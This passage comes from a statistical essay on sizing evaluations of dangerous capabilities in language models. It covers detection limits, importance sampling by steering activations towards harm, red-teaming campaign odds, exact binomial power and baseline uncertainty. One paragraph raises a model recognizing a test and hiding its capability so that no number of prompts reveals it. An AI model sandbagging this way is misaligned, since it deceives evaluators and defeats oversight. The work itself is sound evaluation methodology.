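Below some rate, Kaur argues, no fixed set of prompts of feasible size can certify a model. The argument sets a ceiling of 100,000 independent prompts and asks only that a clean run halve the odds. With the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, the lowest elevated rate that qualifies is

$$r_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{100{,}000\times 0.5} \approx 0.0014\%,$$

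or about one response in 72,000. For lower rates, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The claim is conditional, since nobody has reliable rates for most catastrophic behaviours, and Kaur doesn't assert that any particular one falls below the line.

The arithmetic is right, but the boundary depends on the assumptions behind it. A budget of a million prompts would lower it tenfold, and setting the acceptable rate at zero instead of half the elevated rate would halve it. On the other hand, Kaur assumes independent trials, and a set with many similar prompts provides less evidence than its size suggests. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. By one measure of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks Kaur examined resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled ordinary users' requests.

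Testing each prompt once can also miss harmful answers that a persistent user could get by repeating the prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests. When Olmo-3-7B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to one request (0.3%). When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 17.9% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

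That experiment required more than three million answers per model, so the researchers also developed a method that needs fewer. It is a form of the importance sampling that Dorman and colleagues used. The researchers shift a model's internal activations towards harm and sample answers from this altered model. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%.

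If the same saving applied to Kaur's problem, it would lower the boundary to roughly 0.0001%. This weakens the case for abandoning large tests of rare behaviour without contradicting the theorem, which covers only ordinary counts. The method needs access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one request, so evaluators still have to choose the right requests. If the altered model seldom produces a kind of harm that the original sometimes does, the estimate will usually be too low.

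Skilled red-teaming can cross the boundary in another way. In Kaur's invented example, an expert's campaign elicits the harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, as much as a clean run of about 4,400 prompts when testing for an elevated rate of 0.1%. An acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing the campaign, but only about an 11% chance of producing the clean run. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful one cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

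To use such figures, evaluators have to try the campaign on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. Even a measured success rate would be misleading if the new model recognized the test and hid its capability. More prompts might not help, because a model that consistently hid the capability could show no sign of it however many prompts it was given.

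## Which calculation should set the sample size?

In the running example, a team needs to send 1,102 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the dangerous rate. That figure comes from calculating exact power at every sample size over a wide range. The usual normal formula gives only 775.

### From a claim to a number of prompts

The team starts with the claim that it wants to test, that the model produces dangerous answers more often than the baseline of 0.1%. It then chooses the rate that it must not miss, here 0.5%. *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* (Kunzmann and Lee, 2020) describes the custom in medicine of using either the smallest effect that would matter or the effect that planners think likely. The first can require a very large trial if that effect is close to zero, and the second doesn't account for how unsure the planners are.

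For dangerous capabilities, it is safer to base the sample size on the smallest rate that would change the decision than on the likely rate. A test designed around a likely rate of 1% could easily miss a model at 0.5%. But if the team decided that 0.3% was already too dangerous to miss, it would need 3,410 prompts instead of 1,102.

With the baseline rate $r_0$, the dangerous rate $r_1$ and the significance level $\alpha$ settled, the team does two calculations for each possible number of prompts $n$. The first gives the critical count and the second gives the power:

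$$c(n) = \min\{c : P(K \ge c \mid n, r_0) \le \alpha\}, \qquad \text{power}(n) = P(K \ge c(n) \mid n, r_1).$$

The team should then take the smallest $n$ after which power never again falls below the target. This takes little work because power is lowest just after each rise in the critical count. Those low points are 58% at 819 prompts, 81% at 1,368 and 93% at 1,972. For an 80% target, the first low point above the target is at 1,368, so the team only has to find where power passes 80% between 819 and 1,368 prompts.

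| Power target | First size to reach it | Size after which power stays there | Critical count | Actual false-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,102 | 1,102 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 1,335 | 1,597 | 5 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 1,829 | 2,100 | 6 | 2.0% |

The last two columns describe the plan in the third column. For a target of 80%, the two sizes happen to be equal. For 90%, they differ by 262 prompts. These extra prompts ensure that adding a few more won't reduce power below the target.

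The team should publish the last two columns along with the sample size. The evaluation would falsely flag about one harmless model in 39, whereas "5% significance and 80% power" suggests one in 20. Because of this margin, four events in 1,102 prompts would remain significant at the 5% level even if the true baseline were 0.124% instead of 0.1%.

### Stopping just before a step

A team with a target of 90% power could save 230 prompts by sending 1,367, the largest number at which four events are significant, and would have 91% power. The sample sizes at which power peaks don't depend on the true rate, so a planner can aim for one without knowing how dangerous the model is. In the airline example from SAS, 115 flights give 79.5% power, slightly more than 120, 121 or 122 flights.

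Power is still above 90% if technical faults reduce the sample to 1,335 prompts, but it drops by 10 points if one added response brings the sample to 1,368. The team therefore has to decide in advance which responses it will count.

The more serious weakness is that aiming for a peak relies on an accurate baseline. At a peak, the test's false-alarm rate is already close to the 5% limit, so a higher baseline than assumed can push it over. If the true baseline is 0.12%, the 1,367-prompt plan falsely flags 8.4% of harmless models, while the 1,597-prompt plan flags 4.5%. Aiming for a peak makes sense when the team knows the baseline very well, which is rare when events occur once per thousand prompts.

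### Changing the test

Another way to recover lost power is to make the test less strict. The mid p-value counts only half the probability of the observed result:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = P(K > k) + \tfrac12 P(K = k).$$

Three events in 1,000 prompts have an ordinary p-value of 0.080 but a mid p-value of 0.0496. A team that uses the mid p-value can therefore treat three events as significant, which raises its power from 74% to 88% and its false-alarm probability from 1.9% to 8.0%.

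*False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) notes that a test based on the mid p-value can exceed its nominal level. It quotes Agresti and Gottard, who consider it more sensible to use a method whose actual error rate is close to the nominal level than a method that is always too strict. Fay and Hunsberger (2021), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, cite evidence from two-group comparisons covering 3,125 combinations of sample size and success rate, where the mid p-value typically kept the false alarm rate within 5% in 90–95% of cases.

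The running example is less favourable to the mid p-value because it has one count, few events and a fixed baseline. Between 356 and 1,367 prompts, the mid p-value exceeds the 5% limit at nearly a third of sample sizes. It doesn't remove the sawtooth either. Power falls from 88% at 1,003 prompts to 74% at 1,004, where the mid p-value starts to require four events. Power passes 80% again at 1,102 prompts and stays above it, so the stay-above rule gives the same answer as before.

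A randomized test removes the drops. With 1,102 prompts, it would always count four events as significant and would count three as significant about 33% of the time. The false-alarm probability is then exactly 5%, and power rises from 80% to about 84%. The randomized test would need only about 980 prompts for 80% power, so the whole-number problem adds about 120 prompts to the sample this team needs.

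But chance would then decide the borderline cases. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of a trial in which one of six people succeeds in the first group and seven of nine in the second. The randomized test for these data gives a significant result 70.3% of the time, so two analysts with the same data have a 41.7% chance of reaching different conclusions. The mid p-value averages the p-values that the random draw could produce, so it behaves similarly to the randomized test without needing the draw.

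The most transparent remedy is to set a slightly different alpha before the evaluation. If the team accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 6%, three events are significant with 855 prompts. Power is 80% and the actual false-alarm probability is 5.6%. The team saves 247 prompts, and everyone can see that it accepted a higher false-alarm rate in return. That may be a reasonable trade when missing a dangerous model does more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Adding prompts can still reduce power, though. Just above 880 prompts, significance requires four events and power drops to about 64%.

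Choosing alpha after seeing three events would defeat its purpose, because a team that allows itself either 5% or 6%, depending on the result, is in effect using 6%.

### Comparing designs with the Asimov significance

The exact Asimov significance, which puts the average count into the exact p-value formula, helps when the team is choosing between designs before settling on a sample size. An example is the choice between the two graders compared earlier under Punzi's rule. The lenient grader catches every dangerous response and raises one false alarm per 1,000 prompts, while the strict one catches 80% of dangerous responses and raises 0.25 false alarms per 1,000 prompts.

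With 818 prompts, the two graders have almost the same power, 77.6% for the lenient one and 77.3% for the strict one. With 819, the lenient grader's power falls to 58.5% and the strict grader's stays at 77.3%. Comparing exact power at one arbitrary sample size could therefore show either a near tie or a 19-point advantage for the strict grader. The exact Asimov significance is about 2.4 for the lenient grader and 2.9 for the strict one at both sizes, which correctly indicates that the strict grader is better over the long run.

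After choosing a grader, the team still has to calculate power, because an Asimov significance doesn't include a critical count or an alpha, and the same value can correspond to different chances of success. In the running example with 1,000 prompts, the Asimov significance is 2.68 and power is 74%. An evaluation with 100 expected baseline events and 28.3 expected extra events from the capability has the same Asimov significance but about 83% power.

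### When the baseline is itself measured

A team that estimates the baseline by sending prompts to a model it knows to be harmless faces what physicists call the on/off problem. The name comes from telescopes that point first at a possible source of gamma rays and then at an empty patch of sky. In *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker recommend an exact test for this problem. Statisticians had long used the test to compare two Poisson rates, but physicists and astronomers had largely overlooked it.

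Let $n_{\text{on}}$ be the number of events in the main evaluation and $n_{\text{off}}$ the number in the control sample, which is $\tau$ times as large. If the new model is no more dangerous than the control, each event is equally likely to come from any of the prompts. The chance that an event falls in the main evaluation is then $\rho = 1/(1+\tau)$, whatever the baseline rate. Given the total number of events, the count in the main evaluation follows a binomial distribution, and the unknown baseline drops out of the calculation:

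$$p = \sum_{j=n_{\text{on}}}^{n_{\text{on}}+n_{\text{off}}} \binom{n_{\text{on}}+n_{\text{off}}}{j}\rho^{\,j}(1-\rho)^{n_{\text{on}}+n_{\text{off}}-j} = \frac{B(\rho;\,n_{\text{on}},\,n_{\text{off}}+1)}{B(n_{\text{on}},\,n_{\text{off}}+1)}.$$

The denominator is the beta function, $B(x,y)=\int_0^1 t^{x-1}(1-t)^{y-1}dt$. The numerator is the same integral taken from 0 to $\rho$. Most statistical software provides the ratio as a single function, so the test takes one line of code.

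Bhattiprolu and colleagues derive the same p-value in a different way. They start by treating all background rates as equally plausible, update on the control count, and average the ordinary p-value over the resulting distribution of rates. The agreement is useful because a Bayesian and a frequentist would report the same number here.

The next table shows how much the size of the control sample matters. The middle column gives the p-value for five events in the main evaluation when one would be expected from the control sample. The last column gives the power of a test with 1,102 main prompts at the dangerous rate.

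| Control sample | p-value for five events | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as main sample | 0.109 | 36% |
| Five times as large | 0.015 | 70% |
| Ten times as large | 0.0086 | 74% |
| Baseline known exactly | 0.0037 | 80% |

With a control sample of equal size, the difference between five events and one is not significant, and the evaluation would miss most dangerous models. Even with a control sample of 11,020 prompts, power is six percentage points below the target.

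Extra prompts to the new model can't make up for a small control sample. Suppose the team sends 1,000 prompts to the harmless control model and an unlimited number to the new model, so it knows the new model's rate is exactly 0.5%. It must still rule out a 0.5% rate for the harmless model. As in the rule-out evaluation, that requires at most one event in the 1,000 control prompts. The chance of that is 74%, so power can't be higher. About 1,260 control prompts raise the maximum power to 87%, because the team can then rule out 0.5% even with two events.

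Shihab and colleagues use a simple formula for the same limit in their contamination audits. If the audit has $m$ items and the clean comparison has $n_0$, they replace $m$ with

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac1m + \frac1{n_0}\right)^{-1},$$

which can never exceed $n_0$. With equal samples of 1,102, the effective size is 551.

Approximate formulas are risky when the control sample contains few events. Canonero and Cowan discuss the common estimate $s/\sqrt{b+\sigma_b^2}$, where $\sigma_b$ is the uncertainty in the background. For $s=4$, $b=1$ and a control sample of equal size, it gives an expected significance of 2.83. Their fuller formula gives 1.71, and the exact test gives 1.23 for the average counts of five and one. Cousins and colleagues also warn against treating the background estimate as normally distributed when $Z\sigma_b$ is larger than the background, because the distribution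 then extends well below zero. For a test at the 5% level, that happens when the control sample contains fewer than three events.

Uncertainty about the baseline doesn't reliably remove the steps, as the physicists' medians showed. Power can also fall when people are added to small human trials, where both counts have few possible values. Fay and Hunsberger describe a comparison in which 5 of 9 people succeed in one group and 7 of 7 in the other, with a p-value of 0.0496. Adding an eighth person to the second group raises the p-value whether that person succeeds (0.0510) or fails (0.172). At true success rates of 40% and 90%, the extra person reduces power from 61.9% to 53.7%.

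The on/off test is also stricter than necessary. It's the rare-event version of Fisher's exact test, which uses its full alpha only if the analyst decides some results by tossing a biased coin, as Hakhu (2014) explains in *Unconditional Exact Tests for Binomial Proportions in the Group Sequential Setting*. Hakhu instead calculates in advance how often each possible cut-off would give a false alarm, over all plausible baselines, and chooses the least strict one that stays within alpha. The critical count for a single count is already chosen this way, but with two counts the analyst has many more cut-offs to choose from and can get closer to 5%.

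In *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2026) carry this further with a computer program that chooses which pairs of counts should be significant to maximize average power without exceeding alpha. They report power gains of up to 35% over Fisher's test. The calculation takes less than two hours for trials with up to about 300 participants, so it suits human uplift trials better than evaluations with thousands of prompts. For larger samples, they consider Fisher's mid p-value the best option that isn't strictly exact.

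### Averaging over uncertain baselines

A team that plans before measuring the baseline has another problem, since it doesn't know which rate to put into the power calculation. The laboratory trial with novices shows how badly a single guess can fail, because the real baseline was about a third of the planned one. Statisticians can instead calculate the assurance, which is power averaged over the values that the planners consider plausible. According to *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025), Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced the idea and O'Hagan and colleagues gave it its name. For an uncertain baseline, it is

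$$A(n) = \int \text{power}(n, r_0)\,\pi(r_0)\,dr_0,$$

where $\pi(r_0)$ describes how plausible each baseline is. The team can use this average to plan and still analyse the results with an ordinary significance test. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2025) calls that combination a hybrid design.

Suppose the team assigns a 50% probability to a baseline of 0.1% and 25% each to baselines of 0.05% and 0.15%. It will measure the baseline accurately before setting the critical count, and it keeps the dangerous rate at 0.5%. At 819 prompts, the critical count rises only if the baseline is 0.1%, so average power falls by about 9.5 points instead of 19. A smooth range of baselines would spread the steps over many sample sizes and remove the sawtooth from the forecast.

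Assurance is best for setting an early budget. The sawtooth would return once the team had measured the baseline, so the team should then recalculate exact power for that baseline and adjust the number of prompts if necessary.

In this example, an average power of 80% requires about 1,125 prompts. With that many prompts, power would be 92% at the lowest baseline but only 66% at the highest. A team that must not miss a dangerous model should also look at the 66%, and perhaps plan for the highest baseline it considers realistic.

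The choice of which quantities to average over also matters. *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2023) points out that if the effect size is uncertain too, assurance can't exceed the probability that the effect exists. If a team thinks there's a 40% chance that a model has no dangerous capability, its assurance levels off near 60%, apart from false alarms, however many prompts it sends. The paper's solution is to fix the effect at the smallest size that matters and average only over the other unknowns, so that assurance approaches 100% as the sample grows. This suits dangerous-capability evaluations well because the team sets the dangerous rate by deciding how much risk is acceptable, but doesn't yet know the baseline.

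Baas and colleagues similarly observe that doctors often agree on the smallest worthwhile effect but seldom know the control group's success rate in advance. Kunzmann and Lee warn that authors define assurance, expected power and probability of success in slightly different ways, so a plan should state exactly what it averages over.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All of these calculations assume independent prompts, but a model that answers one version of a request is more likely to answer another. If each template has $m$ versions and the correlation between two results from the same template is $\rho$ (a different quantity from the $\rho$ in the on/off test), the variance of the total count is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

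$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

because each result is correlated with $m-1$ others. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.1$, it is 1.9, so 1,102 such prompts provide about as much information as 580 independent ones. To compensate, the team would need about 2,100 prompts from 210 templates.

The team also has to recalculate the critical count, because events now occur in clusters. The figures below assume that each template has its own event rate, drawn from a beta distribution that gives a correlation of 0.1. With 1,100 prompts from 110 templates, four or more events occur in 7.2% of evaluations of a harmless model, compared with 2.6% if the prompts were independent. A valid test therefore requires five events, and its power is only 57%. With 2,100 prompts, the test requires seven events instead of the six needed for independent prompts, and its power is 81%. The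 design effect therefore gives about the right sample size here, but a team that kept the old critical count would flag too many harmless models.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is an extreme case. As the number of samples $m$ grows, the information from one prompt approaches that of $1/\rho$ independent trials. If the correlation is 0.1, a thousand answers to one prompt give less information about how often the model misbehaves across prompts than one answer to each of ten unrelated prompts. If it is 0.5, they give less than one answer to each of two. Shihab and colleagues therefore treat all the answers to one item as a single outcome. Repeated samples are still useful for estimating how often one particular prompt succeeds.

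When an evaluation has several of these complications, the safest method is to simulate the whole planned analysis. The team writes a program that draws a baseline from its plausible range, gives each template its own rate, generates the model's answers and the grader's mistakes, creates a control sample, and runs the actual significance test. The program repeats this thousands of times each for a harmless model and a dangerous one. The share of significant results is the false-alarm probability for the harmless model and the power for the dangerous one. The simulation also shows the effect of choices that no standard formula covers, such as dropping responses that the grader can't classify.

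With 10,000 simulated evaluations, an estimate of 80% power has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, which is accurate enough to choose a sample size but not to find the exact size at which the critical count changes. The false-alarm probability of three events is 4.996% at 818 prompts and 5.01% at 819, and distinguishing those two probabilities would take roughly ten million simulated evaluations. For a simple count, exact binomial sums avoid this problem. For anything more complicated, the team should fix the critical count in advance, simulate a range of sample sizes around the one it prefers, and choose one where adding or removing a few prompts makes little difference.
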